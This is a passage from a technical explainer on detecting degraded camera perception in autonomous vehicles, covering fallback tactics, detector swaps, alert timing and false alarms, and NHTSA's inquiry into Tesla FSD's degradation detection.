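In good light, the rover's detector finds all the pedestrians, the oracle predicts category 0, and the rover meets its requirements. In dim light, the detector misses two of the pedestrians in front of the rover. The oracle predicts category 1, and the rover now violates a requirement to be in manual mode whenever the category is above 0. Anunnaki then runs a "fail-safe" tactic that switches the rover to manual mode and emails the user.

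The other requirements in this goal model show why the oracle's prediction is necessary. The rover must sound a buzzer and show yellow lights when the detector finds a person, and show green lights when the detector finds nobody. If the detector missed everyone in the dark, the rover would show green lights to the people in its path and still satisfy both rules, violating only the rule based on the oracle.

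Langford concludes that Anunnaki can prevent a collision that using the detector in dim light would otherwise cause. The demonstration supports only the narrower conclusion that the rover changes mode when the oracle predicts degraded detection, and it does not include a count of collisions. Manual mode also protects pedestrians only if somebody is ready to take the controls or the rover stands still until they are, because an email would alert an operator too late to protect a person two metres ahead.

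Anunnaki responds to category 1 more strictly than MoDALAS, which only slows the rover. Anunnaki's goal model requires manual mode for any category above 0, so the distinction between "degraded" and "compromised" has no effect on the rover. The model also allows manual mode in any light, so a person would have to switch the rover back to autonomous driving when the lights came on. This avoids sudden restarts but makes every false alarm more disruptive.

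The published fail-safe tactic has a faulty postcondition. It requires the rover to satisfy goal G3, which is to be in autonomous mode. The tactic has just switched the rover to manual, so G3 must fail even though the overall goal succeeds. A controller that lowered the priority of unsuccessful tactics would then lower the priority of this one, even though it worked. The postcondition should refer to the overall goal instead.

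### Swapping in a retrained detector

Anunnaki can also keep the rover driving by replacing its detector. Enki, the tool that generates varied training conditions, produces a separate detector for each condition, and a service called the model manager switches between them when a tactic requests it. The original detector remains unchanged for ordinary conditions, so a developer can improve the detector for rain, for example, without retraining or revalidating the original.

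The retrained detectors' F-scores can be compared with the original detector's 96.8% in normal conditions. The last column gives the lower limit on each retrained detector's recall, based on its F-score.

| Test condition | Original F-score | Retrained F-score | Lowest possible recall after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random lighting | 2% | 60.7% | 44% |
| Random raindrops | 5% | 87% | 77% |

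The lowest recall occurs when every box is correct, so that missed objects account for the whole loss:

lowest recall = F / (2 − F)

For lighting, the lowest possible recall is 0.607/1.393, or 44%. The true recall could be higher if the detector also drew false boxes. The original detector had a precision of 98.8% in normal light. If the retrained one were equally precise in poor light, its recall would also be about 44%, and it would miss more than half of the people and deer it was supposed to find.

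Each retrained detector performs far better than the original in its own condition, but neither matches the original's normal performance. One has an F-score of 60.7%, which is 36 percentage points below the original's 96.8% and well past the 10% loss that Anunnaki treats as "compromised". The raindrop detector is 9.8 points below the original, a relative loss of 10.1%, so it counts as "degraded" if the threshold is in percentage points but "compromised" if the threshold is relative.

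These scores are averages over random settings, which can include almost black images and drops that cover much of the lens. The lighting detector might do very well at dusk but find nothing in near darkness, so the average cannot show whether a swap is safe in the rover's current light.

After the rover swaps detectors, the oracle will continue to predict "compromised" in dim light, however well the replacement works, because it learned the original detector's failures. That prediction is still useful for deciding when to switch back, but the rover needs another oracle to predict how well the replacement will perform. With three detectors (the original, one for lighting and one for raindrops) and two conditions, there would be six combinations to cover.

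A false alarm can also make the vehicle switch to the wrong detector. The raindrop oracle was 87% accurate in Langford's tests. If it wrongly identified a raindrop on a clear lens, the rover would switch from a detector with an F-score of 96.8% to one trained for a different condition. The developer should therefore test every replacement detector in ordinary conditions too.

A single detector trained for all conditions would avoid these switching errors and not depend on the oracle to identify the condition. However, it might lose some accuracy in clear weather, and each improvement would require validating the whole detector again. Separate detectors make most sense when the conditions are easy to distinguish and need different training.

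### When to swap and when to stop

Swapping is enough only if the replacement meets the vehicle's requirements in the current conditions. The oracle's estimate of those conditions can help with this decision. Suppose a developer requires pedestrian recall of 90% at normal speed and 75% in cautious mode. The invented figures below show how the right response changes with brightness, where 1 is the original image and 0 is black.

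| Brightness | Original detector's recall | Retrained detector's recall | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95% | 92% | Keep the original |
| 0.5 | 60% | 91% | Swap and continue |
| 0.3 | 20% | 78% | Swap and slow down |
| 0.1 | 0% | 15% | Stop or hand over |

The developer should compare each detector with a fixed minimum, and the vehicle should stop if none of them meets it. A rule that always chose the better detector would keep the vehicle driving at a brightness of 0.1, where the retrained detector is better than the original, even if neither met the minimum.

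The same rule applies to raindrops. A retrained detector may cope with blur around the edge of a drop or with a partly hidden pedestrian. If a large drop covers the middle of the road, the vehicle should stop or use another sensor that can see the covered area, even though the detector has a good average score.

If the lighting and raindrop oracles both raise an alarm, Anunnaki has a replacement detector for each condition but not for both together. A detector retrained for dim light may never have been trained on images taken through a wet lens. The vehicle should stop or hand over control unless the developer has tested one of the replacements in both conditions together. It should do the same if another monitor detects a problem that none of the replacements covers.

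The vehicle should slow down or stop before it starts replacing a detector, because loading the new one takes time, during which the old one may be missing people. It should speed up again only when the new detector is producing results and that detector's own oracle predicts that they are good enough. If the computer has enough memory and processing power, it can run both detectors during the change, so that the vehicle is never without one.

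## Delays, false alarms and the choice of fallback

A rule such as "slow down when detection is degraded" works if the warning arrives in time and slowing down is safer than carrying on. Both are usually true for a small rover. For a car on a motorway, a correct warning can come too late, and a sudden response to a false one can cause a crash.

### A time budget

The vehicle keeps moving while its software selects a response. The table below uses invented but plausible delays for a car that travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and brakes at 6 m/s², and a rover that travels at 0.4 m/s and brakes at 0.5 m/s².

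| Step | Time | Car travels | Rover travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera takes an image and the oracle classifies it | 0.1 s | 3 m | 4 cm |
| Filter waits for several images to agree | 0.5 s | 15 m | 20 cm |
| Software chooses a response | 0.1 s | 3 m | 4 cm |
| Brakes take hold | 0.3 s | 9 m | 12 cm |
| Vehicle brakes to a stop | 5 s (car), 0.8 s (rover) | 75 m | 16 cm |
| Total | | 105 m | 56 cm |

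The car travels 15 metres during half a second of filtering, while the rover travels only 20 centimetres. If a person has to take over and needs five seconds to look up and understand the scene, the car travels another 150 metres.

Delays of this size can cause crashes. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examined highway runs in which the vehicle stopped detecting the car ahead for more than 0.4 seconds. When detection resumed, the controller treated the car as a new object. Emergency braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and the vehicle crashed in 27.3% of runs.

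One advantage of an oracle is that it can warn about fog before anybody steps into the road. Fog often thickens over minutes, which leaves plenty of time to slow down, but low sun at the end of a tunnel does not leave that time. Even a moderate reduction in speed, from 30 to 19 m/s, takes about 90 metres when a car brakes at 3 m/s².

Forecasting, which Langford's oracle does not do, could gain some time. Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, argues that a monitor must warn early enough for corrective action to work, and trains networks to forecast safety violations in simulated driving and aircraft taxiing. A reliable forecast three seconds ahead would give the car in the table another 90 metres in which to respond.

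### The highest speed for a given detection range

A vehicle can stop for a stationary object only if the distance it travels before and during braking is no longer than its detection range:

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Here v is the speed, t the total delay before braking, a the deceleration and d the detection range. Solving for v gives the highest speed:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

With a range of 50 metres, a delay of 1 second and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the highest speed that allows a stop within that range is √636 − 6, or about 19 metres per second.

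| Detection range | Delay | Deceleration | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1 s | 6 m/s² | 19.2 m/s (69 km/h) |
| 50 m | 1.5 s | 6 m/s² | 17.1 m/s (62 km/h) |
| 50 m | 1 s | 2 m/s² (snow) | 12.3 m/s (44 km/h) |
| 13.55 m | 1 s | 6 m/s² | 8.1 m/s (29 km/h) |

The last row uses a range from *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. In one of its simulated scenes, a parked vehicle partly hid a stop sign, and a group of detectors became confident about the sign only within 13.55 metres of it. At 30 miles per hour, a car with a one-second delay would travel 13.4 metres before it started to brake, which would put it at the sign.

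The formula requires a detection range for each condition, which a category such as "degraded" does not provide. A developer would have to measure how far away the detector reliably finds people in each condition and store that distance with the category.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 2% of images are degraded, and that the oracle flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. In 10,000 images, the results are:

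| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not degraded | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 flags, or about 16%, are correct. The oracle wrongly flags 10% of good images, but there are 49 times as many good images as degraded ones. To make half the flags correct without missing more failures, the developer would have to cut this false alarm rate to about 1.8%.

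This problem can be hard to see in published results if the test contains many failures. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested an alarm for a driving model that explains its decisions in words. The alarm caught 78.7% of unsafe events in mild image noise, with a false alarm rate of 4.1%, and 60% in heavy fog, with a rate of 10.2%. At least 79% of alarms were correct in every condition, which implies that roughly two in five or more of the heavy-fog samples were unsafe. If only 2% had been unsafe, about 28% of alarms would have been correct in mild noise and 11% in heavy fog. The alarm also needs a clean version of each image for comparison, which a vehicle on the road does not have.

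A flag that is right 16% of the time can still be worth acting on. In the example, there are about 5.4 false alarms for every correct one, so responding is worthwhile if a missed failure is more than 5.4 times as harmful as an unnecessary response. Easing off the accelerator clearly meets this condition, but an emergency stop on a motorway may not.

Because neighbouring images often share the same error, *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts events instead of images. Its best monitor predicts whether a vehicle's planned path will come within a metre of another road user. On recorded drives with four planning systems, the monitor caught only 34% to 54% of these episodes at one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% at one every 30 seconds. The 50 minutes of test recordings were too short to measure its performance at a more tolerable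 rate, such as one false alarm an hour.

### Filters and separate thresholds

A persistence filter passes on an alarm only if it lasts, such as when the oracle flags at least four of the last five images. If the oracle's errors were independent from one image to the next, this rule would raise the detection rate in the example from 90% to 92% and cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 0.05%. About 98% of alarms would then be correct.

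But real errors tend to persist, so the filter will often delay a false alarm rather than prevent it. It will also miss a real reflection that blinds the camera for only two images.

*Evidence of Absence* (2026) tested a filter on a system that listens for approaching vehicles that are still out of sight. Without the filter, the system detected every hidden approach but raised 350 false alarms per hour of hazard-free recording. Requiring a sustained signal reduced this to 185 per hour but lowered the detection rate to 88%. False alarms fell by less than half, far short of the 200-fold reduction in the calculation above. The hourly rates are rough because only about six minutes of the recordings were free of hazards.

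Another kind of filter checks confidence. *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated underwater vehicle in which a neural network diagnoses thruster faults. A separate program accepts or rejects each diagnosis before the vehicle changes how it steers. Developers can adjust the program's thresholds to balance the risk of acting on a wrong diagnosis against the number of diagnoses it accepts. This check does not have to wait for more images, but it does not help when the network assigns high confidence to a wrong diagnosis.

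Separate thresholds for entering and leaving a mode prevent rapid switching, which could affect a rover in gusty dust. Suppose the oracle gives these probabilities of degradation, one per second:

0.20, 0.55, 0.45, 0.65, 0.40, 0.55, 0.35, 0.25

With a single threshold of 0.5, the vehicle would change mode six times. If it entered cautious mode above 0.5 and left only below 0.3, it would change twice and enter no later. If the developer instead raised the entry threshold to 0.6, the vehicle would enter cautious mode two seconds later, and the car would travel 60 metres in that time.

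It is therefore usually better to enter a cautious mode quickly and leave it slowly, although this loses time. If a rover has 20 false alarms an hour and stays in cautious mode for an extra 10 seconds after each, it spends nearly 6% of the hour driving slowly for no reason. A car can also respond in stages, easing off the accelerator at the first flag and braking firmly only after the filter confirms it.

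### Comparing fallbacks

Every fallback creates a hazard of its own:

| Fallback | When it helps | Hazard it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The detector still finds people, but later or less often | Faster traffic may hit the vehicle from behind |
| Widen margins | The vehicle still knows roughly where objects are | Moving away from one object may bring it closer to another |
| Rely on another sensor | The other sensor still works in this condition | Both may fail together |
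| Stop in lane | The vehicle cannot see well enough to move | The vehicle becomes an obstacle |
| Pull over | There is a clear shoulder | The vehicle has to change course with poor perception |
| Hand over to a person | Somebody is alert and can see better | The person may respond too late or see no better |

Fog makes stopping in lane especially dangerous, because the drivers behind may not see the stopped car in time. Under the time budget above, a following car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 105 metres to stop, so a collision is likely if its driver can see only 50 metres ahead. Slowing gradually and leaving the road would be safer, but the vehicle must first confirm that the shoulder is empty. If only the camera can check that, the oracle's warning is also a reason not to pull over, because the check may be unreliable.

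Widening the margins can be a gradual response. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, use a vision-language model to identify the weather, lighting and road surface from a camera image. Their software turns the weather and lighting into a visibility score o, from 0 to 1, and adds this distance to the normal gap behind the car ahead:

extra gap = (d₀ + τv)(1 − o)^α

Here d₀ is a fixed buffer, τ a time, v the speed and α a number between 0 and 1. When α is below 1, the gap grows fastest when visibility first starts to fall, although the paper describes the opposite. The measured gaps agree with the formula, averaging 24 metres on a clear day, 39 metres on a well-lit night with a visibility score of 0.83, and 48 metres on an unlit night.

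Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Perception and Autonomous Navigation Control for Orchard Robots*, suggest that when a robot's view of the path gets worse, it could slow down, keep a greater clearance or steer by the tree rows instead. They also warn that a dense canopy can hide the trunks and block satellite positioning at the same time, so the backup may fail along with the camera.

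A vehicle can also keep driving and accept boxes in which the detector is less confident. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) set a separate confidence threshold for each type of weather, so that the detector would miss no more than 20% of objects. These thresholds met that limit in every type of weather in one dataset, whereas a single threshold failed in fog. But the detector then produced between 1.6 and 117 false boxes per image across the conditions tested. A car could not drive sensibly with 117 false objects per image, so it would need a different fallback in those conditions.

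### The minimal risk condition

A minimal risk condition is the state a vehicle should end up in when it cannot continue. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes it as, roughly, where the vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* describes a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow shuttle with a damaged lidar might stop immediately. MoDALAS's cautious mode is not a minimal risk condition because the rover is still moving.

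Whether a vehicle can reach a good stopping place depends on the road. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback* explains that some systems can stop on a clear shoulder by themselves but must ask a person to take over where there is no shoulder. An oracle's warning may therefore need different responses on different stretches of the same road.

A minimal risk condition isn't always safe. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) lists a straight stop and an in-lane stop as the two simplest ways to reach one, so a car standing in a traffic lane can qualify. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering body SAE raised the problem that a draft UN regulation, which uses the term "mitigated risk condition", did not require manufacturers to report a vehicle that reached this condition in an unsafe place or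 came into conflict with other traffic on the way. GlobalAutoRegs also records that the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the regulation, No. 185, in June 2026. Whatever the reporting rules, a developer should record where each vehicle stops and what happens around it, because a count of successful stops would include the dangerous ones.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance lets engineers use a component they cannot fully verify. They surround it with simpler parts that they can verify. Monitors check the component while it runs, and a trusted controller takes over if the monitors detect a problem.

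*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes such an architecture for taxiing aircraft. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline. Three conventional monitors make their own estimates from GPS, edges in the camera image and inertial sensors, and the system uses whichever estimate has the highest confidence. A separate program then commands the aircraft to taxi at normal speed, slow down or halt.

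Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. Another monitor is meant to help the aircraft recover from a temporary slow or halt command by checking whether the images resemble the network's training data. A behaviour oracle could do the same for a rover by confirming that the dust has cleared before the rover speeds up.

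The trusted controller has to keep working when the main system fails. Iqbal and colleagues report that vehicle designers typically put it on a separate microcontroller, so it can still stop the vehicle if the perception software stalls.

Cofer also asks whether engineers can make the monitors and the backup simpler than the network. For taxiing they probably can, since GPS and inertial sensors also measure the aircraft's position. No similarly simple program can find pedestrians in a camera image. The trusted controller in a car therefore cannot replace the detector, and may only be able to slow down, stop or follow a path that another sensor has checked.

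### AESOP

Choosing between several fallbacks can take longer than detecting the problem. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, address this delay with a system called AESOP. It works as follows:

1. A small language model turns a description of the scene into a list of numbers, and AESOP compares this list with those from earlier, normal operation.
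2. If the scene is too unlike the earlier ones, AESOP asks a larger language model whether to continue or which prepared recovery to use.
3. While it waits, the robot follows a path from which it can still reach every recovery area offered to the larger model. This usually makes it slow down.
4. When the answer arrives, the robot returns to its task or completes the chosen recovery.

In step 3, the recovery paths are identical for as long as the larger model might take to answer. For example, a drone with a car park and a field as recovery areas would fly the shared part of both paths and turn towards one only after the model had chosen.

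Sinha and colleagues tested AESOP on a simulated delivery drone in 500 scenarios, allowing 1.5 seconds for an answer. With AESOP, the drone reached the chosen recovery area every time. A planner that prepared recoveries but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that started planning only after the danger was confirmed succeeded in 15%. These figures don't measure whether the decision itself was right.

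The guarantee holds only if the answer arrives in time. On the researchers' hardware, the fast check took about 0.05 seconds, but with step-by-step reasoning GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 3.1 seconds and GPT-4 almost 19. A car at 30 metres per second would travel 93 metres during the GPT-3.5 Turbo delay and 566 metres during the GPT-4 delay. For listed conditions such as fog, a behaviour oracle could replace the fast check and a stored table could replace the larger model, which would remove most of the delay. The recovery paths would still have to be safe without the camera.

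### Experiments with and without a fallback

The following experiments measured what happens when a vehicle responds to a warning or to its limited view, but none used a behaviour oracle.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* connected its monitor to the brakes in simulated emergencies, which cut the average collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. The rate fell from 36.6% to 0.6% with stationary obstacles, but only from 85.2% to 55.6% with vehicles approaching head-on, because they can still hit a stopped car. Every scenario was dangerous, so the test could not measure how often the monitor would stop a car unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

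Yang and colleagues tested their adjustable margins with a car ahead that braked hard to a stop. A run succeeded if the vehicle stayed in its lane and stopped at a safe distance. The table gives the success rate over 18 runs in each case:

| Controller | Dry, clear day | Wet, rainy night | Snow, clear night |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety margins | 100% | 50% | 6% |
| Fixed margins | 100% | 94% | 50% |
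| Margins adjusted for visibility | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Margins adjusted for road grip | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Margins adjusted for both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adjusting for visibility instead of using fixed margins changed the result of only one run in the rain and none in the snow. Most of the improvement came from knowing that the road was slippery, and an oracle trained on detection failures does not predict grip. A developer should therefore measure grip separately and not rely on a perception warning alone to set a safe speed.

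*Implicit Dual-Control for Visibility-Aware Navigation in Unstructured Environments* (2025) found a larger benefit from accounting for what a vehicle cannot see. In one off-road test, a controller that ignored hidden areas failed in 92% of runs, always by hitting an obstacle it had not observed. A controller that accounted for them failed in 16%, never by collision. The surroundings hid these areas, not fog or glare, so the result supports slowing down when the view is limited but does not show whether a system can detect bad weather.

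Stopping too readily can also reduce the number of tasks a system completes. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a system that rejected unsafe plans and used a conservative fallback had far fewer collisions but completed slightly fewer driving tasks. Giving it more recovery manoeuvres did not necessarily help, and choosing among them at random could be worse than always using the conservative fallback.

A trial of an oracle would need to count both collisions and unnecessary interventions, as *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) does when comparing perception systems. It counts a collision as preventable only if the need to brake arose at least v/(6 m/s²) + 0.4 seconds beforehand, where v is the speed (5.4 seconds at 30 metres per second), and it excludes side and rear impacts. Each system had only two to eight preventable collisions in 465 simulated drives, too few to distinguish the systems reliably. The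 best system braked hard unnecessarily significantly less often than the others, so counting unnecessary braking can reveal differences that collision counts alone would not.

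## Degradation detection in road vehicles

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, has software to detect when its cameras' view is too poor. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether the software fails to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. The agency has alleged a defect but has not established one.

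### How the investigation developed

Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the current stage of the inquiry, Tesla developed a "degradation detection system" as part of the switch and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

One of the crashes under investigation killed a person on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million cars, based on four reported crashes. It upgraded this to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. By then it had identified nine crashes and raised its estimate of the number of cars to 3,203,754. It is also examining six more recent incidents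 that may be related. According to a Reuters report in Malay Mail, an engineering analysis is required before the agency can seek a recall.

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A monitor is supposed to prevent this combination, in which detection fails and the driver gets no timely warning.

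Tesla told NHTSA that its update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. Even in those three, an earlier warning might not have prevented the crash. By Tesla's analysis, the update would apparently have made no difference in the other six. NHTSA's concerns cover both the original system and the updated one.

### What nine crashes can show

The crashes are evidence that the system can fail, but they can't show how often it does. Suppose cars using FSD encounter thick fog or blinding glare 10,000 times, and the system warns the driver in time on 9,900 occasions. If all the crashes happen on the other 100, an investigator who looks only at crashes will find a missing or late warning every time. The investigator would find the same thing if the system had warned in time on only 5,000 occasions and all the crashes had happened on the rest.

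The number of cars does not help much either, because the 3.2 million are cars equipped with FSD, and many of their owners may seldom use it. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a 24-part letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, NHTSA asks for the miles driven each month with FSD and in other modes. That would give a crash rate per mile, but a miss rate requires the number of times the cars met poor visibility.

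The count of nine may also be too low. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the preliminary stage under the same title, reports that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. To measure how well a monitor works, a developer therefore has to record every occasion of poor visibility, including the uneventful ones, and label them all consistently.

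### Why it cannot be called a behaviour oracle

Tesla has not published the system's design. In the July letter, NHTSA names two pieces of software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and asks for the size of their training, validation and test datasets, their classification thresholds, and their counts of correct and incorrect results. These questions suggest that both are trained classifiers that raise an alarm when a score passes a threshold.

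They do not show what the classifiers learned to predict. If people labelled the training images "fog", "glare" or "dust", the software is a weather classifier. If Tesla labelled them by how many vehicles and pedestrians FSD missed, the software is much closer to Langford's design. NHTSA asks for ten random examples of each "condition / scene tag" that triggers the failsafe, which suggests that the labels describe conditions, but the agency may have chosen that term for convenience.

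The distinction would matter for the crashes, because even a perfect fog classifier could warn after FSD had lost track of the car ahead. NHTSA also asks Tesla to describe the detection logic in detail, so the agency may learn which kind of monitor Tesla uses even if the public does not.

### The intervals in the July request

NHTSA's seventh request deals with timing. For each condition that makes FSD hand control back to the driver, the agency wants four intervals:

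| From | To | What a long interval means |
|---|---|---|
| The obscurity first comes into view | The system recognises it | The car drives on without knowing that its view is poor |
| The system recognises it | The system decides to stay engaged or disengage | The car knows about the problem but has not chosen a response |
| The system first detects it | The driver gets an alert | The car knows about the problem but the driver does not |
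| The driver gets an alert | The system disengages | The driver has time to take over, but FSD is still driving with a poor view |

Suppose a fog bank comes into view at 0 seconds. The system recognises it at 4 seconds, alerts the driver at 4.5, decides to disengage at 5 and hands over at 6.5. The intervals, in the order of the table, are 4, 1, 0.5 and 2 seconds. They total 7.5 seconds, although only 6.5 have passed, because the second and third both start when the system recognises the fog.

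Assessors should time a monitor's alerts from when the condition appears, not from when the monitor first reacts to it. A manufacturer could truthfully say that this system alerts the driver within half a second of detecting fog, even though the driver would hear nothing for the first 4.5 seconds after the fog appeared, because the system takes nearly all of that time to recognise it.

A person can mark the video frame in which a dust cloud across the road becomes visible, because the cloud has an edge, but there is no such frame for fog that thickens over ten minutes. For gradual changes, it would make more sense to start timing when the distance at which the car can detect other vehicles falls below the distance it needs to stop. That requires measuring detection range in fog, which NHTSA also asks for. Its eighth request covers the maximum distance at which FSD can detect and classify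 objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, along with the density or visibility at which Tesla measured it.

A long interval between alert and disengagement gives the driver more time, but the car spends that time relying on cameras that the system has classed as inadequate. The car is safer if it slows down during this time, so NHTSA also asks whether FSD brakes, decelerates or steers before or as it disengages.

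The request ends by asking for the conditions that the system cannot recognise at all. These have no intervals to report because the system never issues an alert. A manufacturer can list only the failures it has already found, so even an honest answer will be incomplete, but it would still be useful. If Tesla knew, for example, that the system could not recognise dust at night, it could tell drivers, keep FSD from engaging on dusty roads after dark, or add a sensor. The answer would also help show how hard Tesla had looked for such conditions. A very short list could mean an excellent monitor or very little testing, and the test records that NHTSA requests elsewhere in the letter should help to distinguish the two.

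These questions apply to any monitor, including the Michigan State oracles. Langford reports how often Enlil's oracles assign a single image to the right category, but not how long they take to recognise a dust cloud as it drifts into view.

### Warnings that drivers may not notice

An accurate monitor does not help if the driver misses the alert. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why Tesla made these changes and whether it studied their effect on drivers' ability to recognise that they need to intervene.

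A softer alert can make sense if the system often warns in harmless conditions, because a loud red alarm will annoy drivers and they may learn to ignore it. But a chime would alert drivers wherever they are looking, whereas a driver who is watching the road, as Tesla instructs, may see a silent yellow message on the screen later than one who is not.

For each crash, the agency wants the number of alerts about degraded visibility, sorted into visual, visual with sound, and "non-driver facing". The last group would help explain crashes without a warning. An internal alert that was never shown to the driver would mean that detection worked but the warning failed, while the absence of any alert would mean that detection itself failed. The two failures need different remedies, since better training images would not help if the car had recorded an alert but not shown it to the driver.

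NHTSA also asks about every change since April 2023 that aimed to reduce false detections, and the unnecessary braking they cause, in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real cases. They could have, because the easiest way to get rid of false alarms is to raise the alarm threshold. A new version with fewer complaints about sudden braking may be better at recognising fog, or it may only have a higher threshold. Complaints alone don't show which, so the agency asks for counts of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences.

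What drivers believe about the system affects how they respond to an alert. The July letter lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than FSD has. One is Tesla's claim that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes this has less reason to take over when snow hides the road. In a message in the investigation file, Topka (2025), who directs the agency's defects office, raised the related concern that a new feature might encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD. The driver is FSD's fallback, so the monitor has to give a less attentive driver more time to respond.

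### Tesla's position

Tesla's main technical reply is that glare does not blind its cameras. When an analyst asked about sun glare, fog and dust in April 2025, Musk answered that Tesla uses "direct photon count", according to the transcript in Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*. A camera normally passes the sensor's measurements through an image signal processor, which turns them into a picture that looks right to people. Musk said this step washes out the picture when the camera faces the sun, and that Tesla's software bypasses it. He claimed the car can drive almost straight at the sun, see in what looks like total darkness, and see in fog at least as well as people, probably slightly better.

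Bypassing the camera's image processor can recover some detail that the processor discards. A picture made for a screen usually has 256 levels of brightness, while the sensor in a modern car camera can record 4,096 or more. If the processor turns a bright patch of sky and the white lorry in front of it into the same shade, the sensor's original measurements may still differ. But if the sun is strong enough to push that part of the sensor to its maximum, every pixel there has the same value and bypassing the processor doesn't help.

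Fog is a harder case, because the information is lost before the light reaches the camera. If an object in fog keeps 5% of its contrast at 50 metres, it keeps 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, at 100 metres. That is less than one level in a picture with 256 brightness levels, so the object vanishes. Raw data with 4,096 levels may still contain a trace of it, because the same contrast spans about ten levels.

However, light is noisy. The count from a pixel that collects about 10,000 photons varies by about 100, or 1%, between exposures, which is four times the remaining contrast. Averaging over 100 pixels would cut the noise to 0.1%, so the software might detect a lorry but would have difficulty detecting a pedestrian, who covers far fewer pixels. Raw measurements could therefore extend the camera's range in fog somewhat, but they cannot help when a dust cloud blocks the light completely.

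A system that sees as well as a person in fog could still crash, since people crash in fog too. But a person can at least tell that visibility is poor and slow down. NHTSA is trying to find out whether FSD can do the same.

Musk said in April 2025 that Tesla had made its breakthrough in direct photon counting "some time ago". NHTSA asks whether each car that crashed had the feature and, if not, whether it would have helped. If the cars did have it, it was not enough to prevent the crashes; otherwise, the crashes are little evidence about Tesla's current cameras. NHTSA also asks whether Tesla adjusted the failsafe's thresholds when it introduced photon counting. Tesla should at least have checked them, as it should after any change to a camera's software.

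Tesla has also defended removing radar. In messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Musk wrote that cameras had become so good that ordinary radar added more noise than information. He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed when Tesla made its decision. The article disputes this. A poor radar can make a combined system worse if the software gives it too much weight, but radar could still serve as a cross-check on the cameras, even if Tesla never used it to steer.

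The "Radar Saves Us" document in Electrek's headline is an internal Tesla file that the company gave NHTSA earlier in the inquiry. The agency considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and has asked for the tests and messages behind it. Electrek expects the document to show that radar detects things that cameras miss, but this is a guess from the title, because the contents are not public.

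### The inquiry in December 2026

Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 requests, including those on photon counting, the radar document, the individual crashes and the reduction of false alarms. The answer to the request about intervals and unrecognisable conditions was still due on 12 August.

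The answers do not appear to be public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla asked for confidential treatment of an entire earlier reply, which left no public version. Outside engineers may therefore never see the figures they need to compare Tesla's monitor with others.

As far as public reports show, the inquiry was still open in early December 2026 and had led to no recall or defect finding. *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, 2026), an article on a crash that October, described the inquiry in the present tense.

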